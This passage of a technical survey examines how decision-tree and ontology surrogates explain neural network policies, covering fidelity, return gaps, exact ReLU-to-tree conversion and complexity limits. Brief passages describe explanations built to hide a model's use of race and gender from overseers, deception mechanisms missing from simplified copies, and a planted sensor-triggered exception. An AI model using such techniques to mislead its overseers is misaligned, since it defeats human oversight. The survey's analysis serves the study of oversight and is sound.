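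*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) requires a good fidelity score to rise and fall with a similar information measure, but plain agreement does not always do so. Moving both thresholds in the four-leaf tree to 0.45 lowers its fidelity to 74.75 per cent, slightly below that of the two-leaf tree, yet the four-leaf tree still conveys more than twice as much information as the other.

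Neither measure shows where the errors are. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the trees matched the networks of a team of simulated drones in 97.9 per cent of held-out states. Of the disagreements, 68 per cent were in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7 per cent were when another drone was close enough to risk a collision. The trees therefore gave a good estimate of the collision risk, at 0.3 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent in simulations of the networks. They were less accurate about the chance that the team would capture all its targets, which they put at 43.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the networks.

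The researchers needed those simulations because high fidelity guarantees very little over a long episode. Until the first disagreement, tree and network behave identically. If they disagree in a share ε of states, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H × ε, which gives this worst-case bound:

```
network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2
```

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. For the bound to guarantee that the network's risk is at most one percentage point higher than the tree's, the two would have to disagree in no more than one state in 20,000.

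An extracted tree's wrong actions can come from the features it tests as well as from its size. When the drone trees could test only the 14 raw observations, their fidelity was 78.2 per cent. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised it to 97.9 per cent at the same maximum depth, so much of the loss had come from the limited set of features.

### Lost action probabilities

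A stochastic network gives every action a probability, but a tree with one action per leaf keeps only the most probable action. Suppose a stochastic version of the braking network brakes with probability 0.95 in one state and 0.55 in another. A tree that predicts braking in both states matches the more probable action each time, so its fidelity is perfect. But the tree doesn't show that the car fails to brake 45 per cent of the time in the second state.

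*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures this kind of disagreement as the average squared difference between the two probabilities. If we treat the tree's prediction as a probability of 1, the squared difference is 0.0025 in the first state and 0.2025 in the second.

Storing action probabilities in the leaves recovers some of what is lost. But if a leaf gives braking a probability of 0.75, the network might always brake in three quarters of the leaf's states and never in the rest, or it might brake with probability 0.75 in every state. More tests could remove the uncertainty in the first case, but no explanation could in the second, because the network's policy is itself random. If A is the action, L the leaf and S the full state, a better tree could reduce the uncertainty about the action by at most H(A | L) − H(A | S).

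Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to keep a small simulated grid running by switching connections inside substations. The network chose among 219 possible actions, and during training the entropy of its policy fell from 5.35 to 1.40, measured with natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.40 is equivalent to an even choice among about four actions, so the trained network was still far from deterministic.

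Dmitruka and Freivalds then extracted a tree of depth 18 with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states, and one of the network's three most probable actions in 99.9 per cent. When it didn't choose the most probable action, it therefore nearly always chose the second or third most probable.

Both figures should be compared with a baseline, though. The network relied heavily on two actions, and a single leaf of the tree covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always predicts the more common of the two. If test states reach that leaf at the same rate, a tree that predicted this action everywhere would match the network's first choice at least 67.9 per cent of the time, and the other 99 leaves would add at most 10.4 percentage points. The 99.9 per cent is also easy to achieve if the network usually ranks those two actions among its top three.

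The training data made the network's first choice harder to learn. Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled three actions for each state from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They think this explains why a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees, matched the first choice in only 63.3 per cent of states even though it can represent more complicated boundaries.

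### Lost return

The return gap compares what the network and the tree earn when each controls the agent:

```
return gap = J(network) − J(tree)
J(π) = expected return when policy π chooses every action
```

Measuring it requires running the tree, since its mistakes affect which states come next. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from ten trained networks. Five of their results show the range:

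| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 3,875 |
| Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 2,102 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 | −84 |

Ringer and Tokic attribute the two large gaps to the limit on the number of leaves. The negative gap in Lunar Lander means the tree landed the spacecraft better than the network it imitates. Ringer and Tokic suggest the network had overfitted and that simplifying it helped.

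The power-grid tree also outperformed its network. Its mean return was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37. The random forest earned almost the same return as the tree, 5,581, despite its much lower fidelity. One explanation Dmitruka and Freivalds offer is that the network sometimes picked a poor action at random when several had similar probabilities, while the tree always made the same choice. Testing the network with its most probable action every time would show how much of the improvement came from this. Despite its higher return, the tree wasn't always safe, and in one episode it briefly pushed a power line more than 20 per cent over its limit.

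Qian and Zhao found that how often a surrogate matched its network was not a reliable guide to how well it played. They used SILVER, a method that fits simple surrogates to states near the boundaries between a network's actions. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of features for each action, matched its network in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched a different network in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored slightly higher than it did. Road Runner has 18 actions, so 54.7 per cent is still far better than chance. SILVER fitted each surrogate to only one boundary state for each pair of actions, or 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner.

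These mismatches are possible because, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor task, a few decisions matter far more than the rest. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) describes a similar result for trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees predicted more than 99.9 per cent of actions correctly on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

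A single figure for return also doesn't show which states lead to trouble. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, note that a tree fitted only to actions omits how much return the agent can expect from each state and how the state will change next. Their trees predict the action, the return and the change in state. For a Lunar Lander network, a 450-leaf tree showed that the craft took a wider route and earned less when it approached from the right, although the task is symmetrical. Because the same leaves have to serve all three predictions, the action predictions can be less accurate. In a simple driving task, a tree that weighted all three equally was noticeably worse at predicting actions than one fitted to actions alone when both had around 50 to 100 leaves, but almost as good with more leaves.

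### Should the tree imitate the network or do the task well?

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, identified a conflict between these goals in work on classifiers. Let f(x) be the network's answer, g(x) the answer from the extracted rules, and h(x) the correct answer:

```
fidelity = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ f(x)]
accuracy = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ h(x)]
```

Extracted rules lose accuracy if they reproduce the network's mistakes and lose fidelity if they correct them. Suppose the braking network does not brake at a speed of 0.50 and a gap of 0.52, but the car should because the road is wet. With only two actions available, a tree can either match the network by predicting no braking or drive more safely by predicting braking.

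Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two projects. Researchers who use a network as a tool for producing accurate, readable rules should ignore fidelity, while those who use rules to understand a particular network should ignore accuracy. In the second project, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how the network works.

Bewley applied this argument to agents and asked researchers whether they are building a readable agent or interpreting an opaque one. An agent's task usually has no list of correct actions, so return takes the place of accuracy. This makes the conflict worse, because very different policies can earn the same return, as when one car brakes early and gently and another brakes late and hard. Matching the network's return therefore doesn't show that the tree behaves like the network.

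The conflict between matching the network's decisions and preserving its return arises because a readable tree is too small to match the network everywhere. Its designer must therefore choose which errors to accept. VIPER, for example, accepts disagreements that reduce the return only slightly. Bewley objects that the VIPER paper then analyses the tree to prove properties of the network, although the tree learned from states that the tree itself visits.

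Experiments on ordinary prediction tasks show that a surrogate can match a network closely and still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67 per cent of the variation in actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78 per cent, and the network for 87 per cent. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network accurate.

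An overseer whose network will stay in control needs a tree with high fidelity. A tree that performs better than the network can be a worse explanation of it. An overseer who used the power-grid tree to forecast the network's performance would expect the grid to survive for three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, when it survives in only 37 under the network, and would miss the failures they are looking for. If the overseer is willing to replace the network with the tree, return becomes the right measure and fidelity stops mattering, because the tree is then the policy.

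Bewley and Zhou both reject compromises between the two goals, but an overseer can still treat some disagreements between the tree and the network as more serious than others. The overseer can give dangerous states more weight when calculating fidelity and still require the tree to reproduce the network's mistakes. Reporting return as well does no harm if readers know what each number means. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* reports both how long its tree balances the pole and how closely the tree's forces match the network's, but only the second figure is evidence that the tree describes the network.

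### States nobody sampled

Every fidelity score depends on which states the researchers used to calculate it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes complete fidelity over all possible inputs from empirical fidelity on a finite set of points. For an agent, Bewley lists three sets: the states the network visits, the states the tree visits when it acts, and states chosen because they are important or relevant to a particular question. The first is the natural default for an overseer because the network is in control, but it leaves out states the network hasn't yet encountered.

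Suppose a record of the braking network contains only gaps of 0.2 or more, and two trees each have a measured fidelity of 100 per cent on that record. For smaller gaps, the first tree always predicts braking and the second never does, but the record can't show which tree is better. Over the whole square, the first has a fidelity of 98 per cent and the second 82 per cent, and the second is wrong in exactly the states where a fast car is about to hit something.

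Real surrogates have the same problem. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained neural networks to copy other networks from their outputs, then made thousands of slightly altered versions of each copy. When the task was predicting people's incomes, some high-fidelity versions disagreed with the copy they came from on 8 to 10 per cent of people. A fidelity score therefore doesn't identify a single explanation, and two overseers using surrogates with equally good scores could make different predictions about the same case.

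The differences are larger on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations. One simplified version made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. An engineer would have underestimated the original's performance on new inputs by relying on the first simplification, and overestimated it by relying on the second. A decision tree fitted to a limited record has the same weakness, although this study did not use trees.

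A surrogate can fail more in some new situations than in others. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network learned to predict house prices from data on middle-income areas. A linear surrogate accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions in those areas, about the same in the highest-income areas, and 29 per cent in the lowest-income areas. The highest- and lowest-income areas were both outside the training data, and the surrogate's score in middle-income areas could not be used to predict which of them would be a problem.

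The 2026 studies have similar gaps. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded states only when at least one power line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so their tree had no examples of what the network does when no line is that heavily loaded. The drone trees' safety results are based on random starting positions, and the researchers warn that clustered ones could give different results.

An overseer with access to the network can reduce this loss by deliberately choosing states, getting the network's action for each and calculating a separate fidelity score for them. For the data-centre cooling agent, the overseer would construct plausible January states before January arrives. The usefulness of the score would depend on how closely those states resemble the real ones.

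### The network's internal computation

Even a tree that predicts every action correctly may use different features from the network. Suppose the car also has a microphone, and engine noise always rises exactly in line with speed. The network uses the speed sensor, but a tree that tests noise instead would make identical predictions in every recorded state. If a mechanic then fits a quieter engine, the tree will predict that the car brakes later than it actually does, because the network still responds to speed.

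Something similar may have happened with the power grid. To see which features mattered, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured the effect on each policy. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that engineers may find the tree's tests easier to check, but its rules could fail if the same connections occurred under different electrical conditions. Shuffling gives only a rough guide to a feature's importance when features are correlated, as they are likely to be in a power grid.

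Someone can exploit this freedom to mislead an overseer. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still hide the features that would make people distrust a model, because other features can stand in for them. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that left both out and used features such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing this explanation than after seeing the classifier's actual rules.

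*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement about reasons separately from agreement about answers, using pairs of language models answering yes-or-no questions. The study compared how strongly each model favoured "yes", then removed one sentence at a time from the text and compared how much each removal changed the answer. Across 11 models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, and the difference narrowed when the study looked separately at questions with the same correct answer. The result still shows that two models can largely agree on answers while relying on different parts of the text.

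If a surrogate lacks a feature or mechanism, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks it too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises this problem for researchers who look for signs of deception in a simplified copy of a model's computations. If they find none, the original model may still contain a mechanism for deception. Similarly, a decision tree for bail that has no test for race does not show that the network ignores race. To find out, an overseer has to change the recorded race in the network's input, along with any features that could stand in for it, and see whether the decision changes.

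## How large would a tree have to be to lose nothing?

An oblique tree reproduces the braking network exactly with a single test, which no finite staircase can do. For a large family of networks, some finite oblique tree matches the network in every state. Such a tree can be constructed mechanically, but its size is a problem.

### From network to tree

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a fixed function to the result, z. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function is max(0, z). The unit is on and outputs z when z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

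Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. Units that are off contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes a weighted sum of its inputs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the output is a weighted sum of the original features. Each on-off pattern therefore has its own formula, which holds in every state that produces the pattern.

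Two hidden units are enough to build the braking network, with x for speed and y for the gap:

```
unit 1 = max(0, x − y)
unit 2 = max(0, y − x)
score  = unit 1 − unit 2
brake if the score is above 0
```

To convert this network into a tree, we first test whether unit 1 is on ("Is x − y above 0?"), then whether unit 2 is on ("Is y − x above 0?"). This gives four paths:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Where it happens | Score |
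|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | speed above gap | x − y |
| off | on | speed below gap | x − y |
| off | off | speed equal to gap | 0 |
| on | on | nowhere | none |

The last path is impossible, so we can delete it. On the other three, the score equals x − y, so the tree shrinks to one test, "Is x − y above 0?"

Other networks have a different formula for each pattern. Suppose a more cautious car also reacts to high speed alone:

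```
unit 1 = max(0, x − y)
unit 2 = max(0, x − 0.8)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.1
brake if the score is above 0
```

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | The car brakes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.1 | never |
| on | off | x − y − 0.1 | x − y is above 0.1 |
| off | on | x − 0.9 | x is above 0.9 |
| on | on | 2x − y − 0.9 | 2x − y is above 0.9 |

Three of the four patterns need one more test to decide the action, so the finished tree has six tests and seven leaves. It agrees with the network everywhere, but a smaller tree does too. The car brakes whenever any of the three conditions in the last column holds, so a chain of three tests with four leaves gives the same actions. Mechanical conversion produces a tree that loses nothing, but a much smaller one may exist.

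### How the number of patterns grows

Every additional ReLU unit doubles the number of conceivable activation patterns. Aytekin (2022) calculates in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that a network with d hidden units is equivalent to a tree of depth d with 2ᵈ leaves. A first layer of 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Jaakkola and Lee present the same doubling as an advantage in *Locally Constant Networks*, because M neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The network can be compact because the leaves share the same weights, but writing out the tree means writing out each leaf separately.

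With few features, most of these patterns are impossible. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line across the square of speeds and gaps, and n lines can divide a square into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 64 units, the maximum is 2,081 pieces.

Depth raises this limit. A unit in the second layer also switches along a straight line within each piece, but the line can be different in every piece because the formula changes. The second layer can therefore cut each piece as many times as the first layer cut the square, and the two limits multiply. The table compares networks with the same 64 units:

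| Hidden layers | Features | Conceivable patterns | Upper limit on patterns that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,081 |
| Two layers of 32 | 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 279,841 |
| Two layers of 32 | 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 billion |

### Exact conversion in practice

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) introduced an exact conversion of ReLU classifiers into trees and a second method that learns a tree from the network's internal activity. The exact conversion preserved the network's behaviour better, but the learned trees were more compact. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

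Aytekin extends the argument to other designs, including convolutional and recurrent networks, and says it covers any activation function. For smooth functions such as tanh, however, the equivalent tree is infinitely wide because the slope changes continuously, and Aytekin concedes that this might not be useful. A network with smooth units therefore has to be approximated before it can be written as a finite tree.

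Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² and converted it into a tree with 16 leaves. Many of the tree's paths were impossible, such as one that required x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. Removing them left five leaves, each with a straight-line formula. The tree shows that the network did not learn that the curve is symmetrical, since its outermost pieces begin at −1.16 on one side and 1 on the other. Beyond those points the network's output follows a straight line, so its errors grow as x moves further out.

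In a tree that represents a policy, each leaf must name an action. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that builds such trees from networks that score every action and choose the highest-scoring one. The algorithm adds tests for the hidden units first, then tests that compare the actions' scores. It adds a test only if both answers are possible given the tests above it. The resulting tree chooses the same action as the network in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

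Chang and colleagues converted all their controllers for Mountain Car and cart-pole in less than a minute each. Compared with a tree that splits on every unit, removing impossible branches eliminated a larger share of the nodes as the networks gained layers. They prove that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but the exponent is the number of features multiplied by the number of layers, so the bound grows exponentially with either of them. The cart-pole trees, with four features, grew faster than the Mountain Car trees, with two.

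Their smallest example has one hidden unit and three leaves. Two adjacent leaves give the same action, so one test would be enough. The tree can therefore be larger than necessary even after the algorithm removes every impossible branch.

This work aimed to help computers check controllers rather than help people read them. Proving that the car reaches the top of the hill in time was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network, and the equivalent check for cart-pole was up to twice as fast. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses a similar conversion to produce oblique-tree policies whose depth equals the number of neurons.

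*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) reports tree sizes for larger networks. Its method, RENTT, builds only the paths that at least one example in the dataset follows.

| Network | Hidden units | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aytekin's y = x² network | 4 | 16 leaves | 5 leaves |
| Monke and colleagues' eight small networks | 12 | 4,096 patterns | 39 to 398 nodes |
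| Monke and colleagues' forest-cover network | 96 | 8 × 10²⁸ patterns | 7,638,684 nodes |

The forest-cover network predicts which trees grow on a patch of land from 54 features. It is tiny by the standards of current AI, yet its decision tree has more than seven million nodes even after compaction. Tree size also overstates how complicated some networks are. One of the small networks had learned 4a + b + 0.001c almost perfectly, but its tree had 48 nodes.

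RENTT's trees are exact only for on-off patterns that occur in the data. A new state can produce a pattern for which the tree has no path, and the engineer then needs the original network to add one. Like an ordinary surrogate, the tree may therefore not show an overseer what the network would do in an untested state, but it fails visibly instead of predicting a wrong action. Monke and colleagues note that removing only impossible patterns would avoid these missing paths but take much more time and memory.

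They also describe the trees as "too complex to understand", mainly because each test combines several features. They therefore summarise each tree by how strongly each feature affects the output, which again loses some information. For instance, if a network computes the absolute value of x, the slope is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Each leaf has the correct slope, but their average is 0, which makes x appear to have no effect.

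### The least possible loss at a given size

An exact tree is often too big to read, so an overseer may accept a smaller explanation with some mistakes. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies how accurate an explanation of a given size can be, whatever its form.

Rao measures size by Kolmogorov complexity. For a network f, this is K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input. It depends on the network's behaviour, not its number of weights. A network with a million weights that brakes exactly when speed exceeds the gap has a very low K(f), because a one-line program does the same thing.

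The main definition gives the smallest error that any explanation g can achieve with k bits:

```
ε(k) = smallest error(f, g) over all explanations g with K(g) ≤ k
```

The error can be an average over states or the largest error in any state. If a wrong action counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, the average error is one minus fidelity. Allowing more bits never increases ε(k), because every explanation that was short enough before still is.

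The two-leaf braking tree takes about as many bits to write as the perfect rule, "brake if x > y", yet it is wrong in a quarter of states. A tree can therefore be far less accurate than the best explanation of the same length.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the network must differ from it on at least one input. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose an explanation g has a shorter program than the shortest program for f, but gives the same output as f for every input.
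2. The program for g is then also a program for f.
3. So f has a program shorter than its shortest program, which is a contradiction.

It follows that a perfect explanation needs at least K(f) bits. The network's own shortest program achieves this, so K(f) is exactly the minimum.

### How much loss does the theorem prove?

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong in at least one state. Suppose a network follows the braking rule everywhere except at one combination of speed and gap, each specified to 50 decimal places, where it fails to brake. A perfect explanation must include those 100 digits, or about 330 bits. "Brake if x > y" omits them and is wrong only in that one state, which the car will almost certainly never encounter. The exception would matter a great deal if someone had planted it and could feed those readings to the sensors, but the theorem applies equally to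 harmless and dangerous exceptions.

Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero for every explanation shorter than K(f). This is wrong if some states have no weight in the average. A cooling agent might follow a simple rule in summer and a very complicated one in winter. If the average covers only summer days, a description of the summer rule has an average error of zero, even though it is far shorter than any program for the agent's full behaviour.

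A larger loss is provable for random functions. Suppose a policy has 20 yes-or-no features, which give about a million states, and a coin toss decides the action in each state. Any one explanation would match this policy in about half the states by chance, and there are too few short explanations for any of them to be likely to do much better. With overwhelming probability, every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong in at least a quarter of the states.

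Rao states this result for explanations of up to nearly a million bits, which is too strong. A program of slightly more than 900,000 bits could list the correct actions for 900,000 states and guess the rest, and it would be wrong in only about 7 per cent of states. Trained policies are also far from random. They usually choose the same action in similar states, which is why small trees can imitate them.

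Rao concludes that no regulatory system can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone does not support that conclusion, because an error in one state out of billions may well be negligible. A regulator would need to know how quickly ε(k) falls for the particular network, which nobody can calculate in general because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

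### Program length and human difficulty

Rao assumes that program length measures the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, but exact conversion gives a counterexample. The forest-cover network and its complete tree behave identically, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity, even if the network fits in a small file and the tree has more leaves than anyone could store. Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot measure any difference in readability between two forms of the same policy.

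Short programs can also be very hard for people to use. A policy might multiply the speed by a large number, discard all but the last digit of the result, and brake if that digit is odd. The program takes one line, but a reader would have to work through every state to learn when the car brakes. A table of speed limits for 10,000 roads needs a long program, yet anyone can look up a road in it. Finding out how a tree's size affects readers would take experiments with people.

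K also depends on the choice of programming language. Rao cites a standard result that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That difference is negligible for a function that takes billions of bits to describe. But a tree with five tests may be much shorter than the translator, so the theory gives no meaningful ranking of explanations that small.

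### Smooth functions and the number of features

Rao's results on smooth functions address how fast explanations grow. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. A network's scores can be L-Lipschitz, but its choice of action can't, because it changes abruptly when a state crosses the boundary between two actions.

To approximate such a function, Rao divides the space of d features into equal boxes and assigns one constant value to each. With every feature between 0 and 1, an error of at most δ requires this many boxes along each side:

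```
m = L√d / (2δ), rounded up
total number of boxes = mᵈ
```

Each box could be a leaf of an ordinary tree. With L at 1 and an error of at most 0.1, two features need 64 boxes, four need 10,000 and eight need about 2.6 billion. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. For a fixed number of features, it grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

These figures show how many boxes are enough, but they don't show how many bits every explanation must use. Rao offers a lower bound to confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but the rearranged bound requires only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, ignoring constants. For eight features and an error of 0.1, that is about 27 bits. Even this bound cannot hold for every smooth function, because a function that always outputs 0 is smooth and needs almost no explanation.

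Some smooth functions require exponentially long explanations. A function might either rise or dip slightly in the middle of each box, independently of the other boxes. An explanation accurate enough to show which happens in each box needs about one bit per box. But eight weights and a constant are enough to explain a network whose score is a weighted sum of eight features, and adding six irrelevant sensors to the braking car doesn't lengthen its rule. High-dimensional inputs make long explanations possible, but whether a policy needs one depends on what it has learned.

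### Why local explanations can be simpler

Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in the region it covers. For example, when the cautious car's speed is at most 0.8, the rule "brake if speed exceeds the gap by more than 0.1" is exactly right, and the other two conditions in the car's chain of tests are unnecessary.

In a ReLU network, each on-off pattern provides a local explanation of this kind, because one formula gives the exact scores throughout its region. But the formula is useful only if the reader knows where it stops applying, and specifying one region of the forest-cover network could take up to 96 inequalities, one per hidden unit. To know what the network does everywhere, the overseer needs the formulas and boundaries for all the regions, which together make up the full tree.

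### Matching actions and matching scores

The size of a lossless tree also depends on what it has to preserve. A tree that tests x − y and has two leaves, "brake" and "do not brake", reproduces every action of the braking network but not its scores, which vary continuously with the distance from the diagonal. No finite tree with a constant in each leaf could match the scores exactly, although a single leaf containing the formula x − y would.

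Kumar (2026) proves in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* that when a network with one hidden layer approximates a decision tree, matching the tree's decisions and matching its scores can differ greatly in difficulty. Surrogate extraction is the opposite task, approximating a network with a tree, so the result doesn't show how large a tree must be to match a network.

Suppose the tree that brakes when the gap y is below 0.5 outputs 1 for braking and 0 otherwise. A network could make the same decisions by computing the score 1 − y and braking when it is above 0.5, but its score would differ from the tree's output by 0.25 on average. At a gap of 0.45, for instance, the score is 0.55 and the tree's output is 1.

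The network's score has to change more abruptly at the boundary to get closer to the tree's output. Kumar measures the difficulty by Radon total variation, which reflects how large the network's weights must be, even with unlimited units. With one feature, the Radon total variation of a ramp is the total change in its slope. A ramp from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so its slope changes by 10 at each end, for a total of 20. Over a width of 0.01 the total is 200, and for the tree's sudden jump it is infinite.

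Kumar proves that the cost is also infinite for trees with more features. When a tree combines tests on different features, replacing every sharp test with a short ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves the cost infinite. Blurring the whole tree evenly makes the cost finite, but the bound on it then grows exponentially with the number of features. However, a smooth score with a finite cost can reproduce the tree's decisions exactly for a box-shaped region.

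Surrogate trees raise the same issue, since a tree with perfect fidelity can still lose the network's action probabilities.

### Does the gap theorem apply to ontologies?

The complexity gap theorem applies to any explanation that assigns an action to every state, whatever language it is written in. An ontology can do this if its axioms determine when the agent takes each action. A reasoner (a program that draws conclusions from axioms) can then work out the action for any state. The axioms and the reasoner together form a program for the network's behaviour, so if they give the right action in every state, they can't be shorter than K(f).

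A logical language that can compare speed with the gap may still need far fewer symbols than an ordinary tree, but an oblique tree achieves the same reduction with a single test.

The small ontology of vehicles, obstacles, speeds and gaps does not assign actions, so it is not an explanation in Rao's sense, and the theorem sets no minimum length for it.

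## What does an ontology capture of a network, and what does it miss?

An ontology of vehicles and obstacles contains no information about a particular network until someone connects its concepts to that network. Researchers do this in four main ways. They train small classifiers to detect concepts in the network's hidden activations, search an ontology for a concept that describes what activates a neuron, use a logical description as a surrogate for a network that classifies graphs, or learn logical rules from a record of an agent's behaviour. Only the rule-learning work explains policies. The rest explains classifiers, but researchers could try the same techniques on a policy that picks one of a few actions, because such a policy also sorts states into classes.

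### How to read an axiom

Description logic has names for classes, roles and individuals. A class is a set of things, a role is a relation between two things, and an individual is one particular thing. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, give the grammar of a basic description logic called ALC, which combines these names into longer class expressions:

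| Expression | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| ¬C | everything that is not a C |
| C ⊓ D | everything that is both a C and a D |
| C ⊔ D | everything that is a C, a D or both |
| ∃R.C | everything with an R link to at least one C |
| ∀R.C | everything whose R links all lead to Cs |

An axiom relates two class expressions. This one comes from an ontology of toy trains:

```
∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain
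```

The axiom means that anything with at least one reinforced car and at least one passenger car is a war train. The symbol ⊑ works in one direction only, so the axiom does not imply that every war train has such cars. With ≡ in place of ⊑, the implication would hold in both directions.

∀R.C is easy to misread because it also covers things with no R links. For example, "all its cars are empty" is true of a train with no cars. The same ontology therefore defines an empty train as one that has at least one empty wagon and whose cars are all empty wagons or locomotives.

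General axioms like these form the TBox, and facts about individuals form the ABox. If the ABox records that train 1 has wagons 1 and 2, that wagon 1 is a reinforced car and that wagon 2 is a passenger car, a reasoner can conclude that train 1 is a war train.

Description logics differ in what they can express. EL has only ⊓ and ∃, which keeps reasoning fast. ALCQ adds counting to ALC, as in "at least two passenger cars". Confalonieri and Guizzardi note that richer languages capture more of the intended meaning, but reasoning in them can become impractically slow or no longer be guaranteed to find every consequence.

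ALC has no numbers. The Web Ontology Language, OWL, can compare a number with a fixed threshold, which is enough to write the two-leaf braking tree as an axiom:

```
BrakingVehicle ≡ Vehicle ⊓ ∃hasGap.[below 0.5]
```

This axiom is wrong in the same quarter of states as the tree is. The true rule compares an individual's speed with its own gap, but standard OWL has no built-in way to compare two such numbers, so expressing the rule would require an extension of the language.

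### Detecting concepts in hidden activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, looked for an ontology's concepts inside three image classifiers. They trained each network on 25,000 drawings of trains to recognise one type, A, B or C, and each reached about 99 per cent accuracy. Type B, for example, covers passenger trains and long freight trains. The researchers wrote the toy-train ontology to describe the wagons and their contents, but they did not use its concepts or axioms to train the networks. The only label on each image was whether it showed the type that the network had to recognise.

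For each concept, the researchers trained a mapping network. It takes the activations, the numbers that the main network's later layers compute for an image, and outputs whether the image shows the concept. The mapping networks are tiny, with either one neuron or 16 neurons in three layers, and were trained on 800 labelled images. The main network stays unchanged.

A network's activations should carry information about the concepts its task requires. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a concept relevant if, in some situation, learning that it applies lets a reasoner conclude the train's type. Mapping networks were usually most accurate on relevant concepts. Having an open-roofed car is irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network could detect it reliably. One exception revealed a bias in the training data. Being a long train is irrelevant to type C, but the type C network had learned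 to represent it because most of its type C images happened to show long trains.

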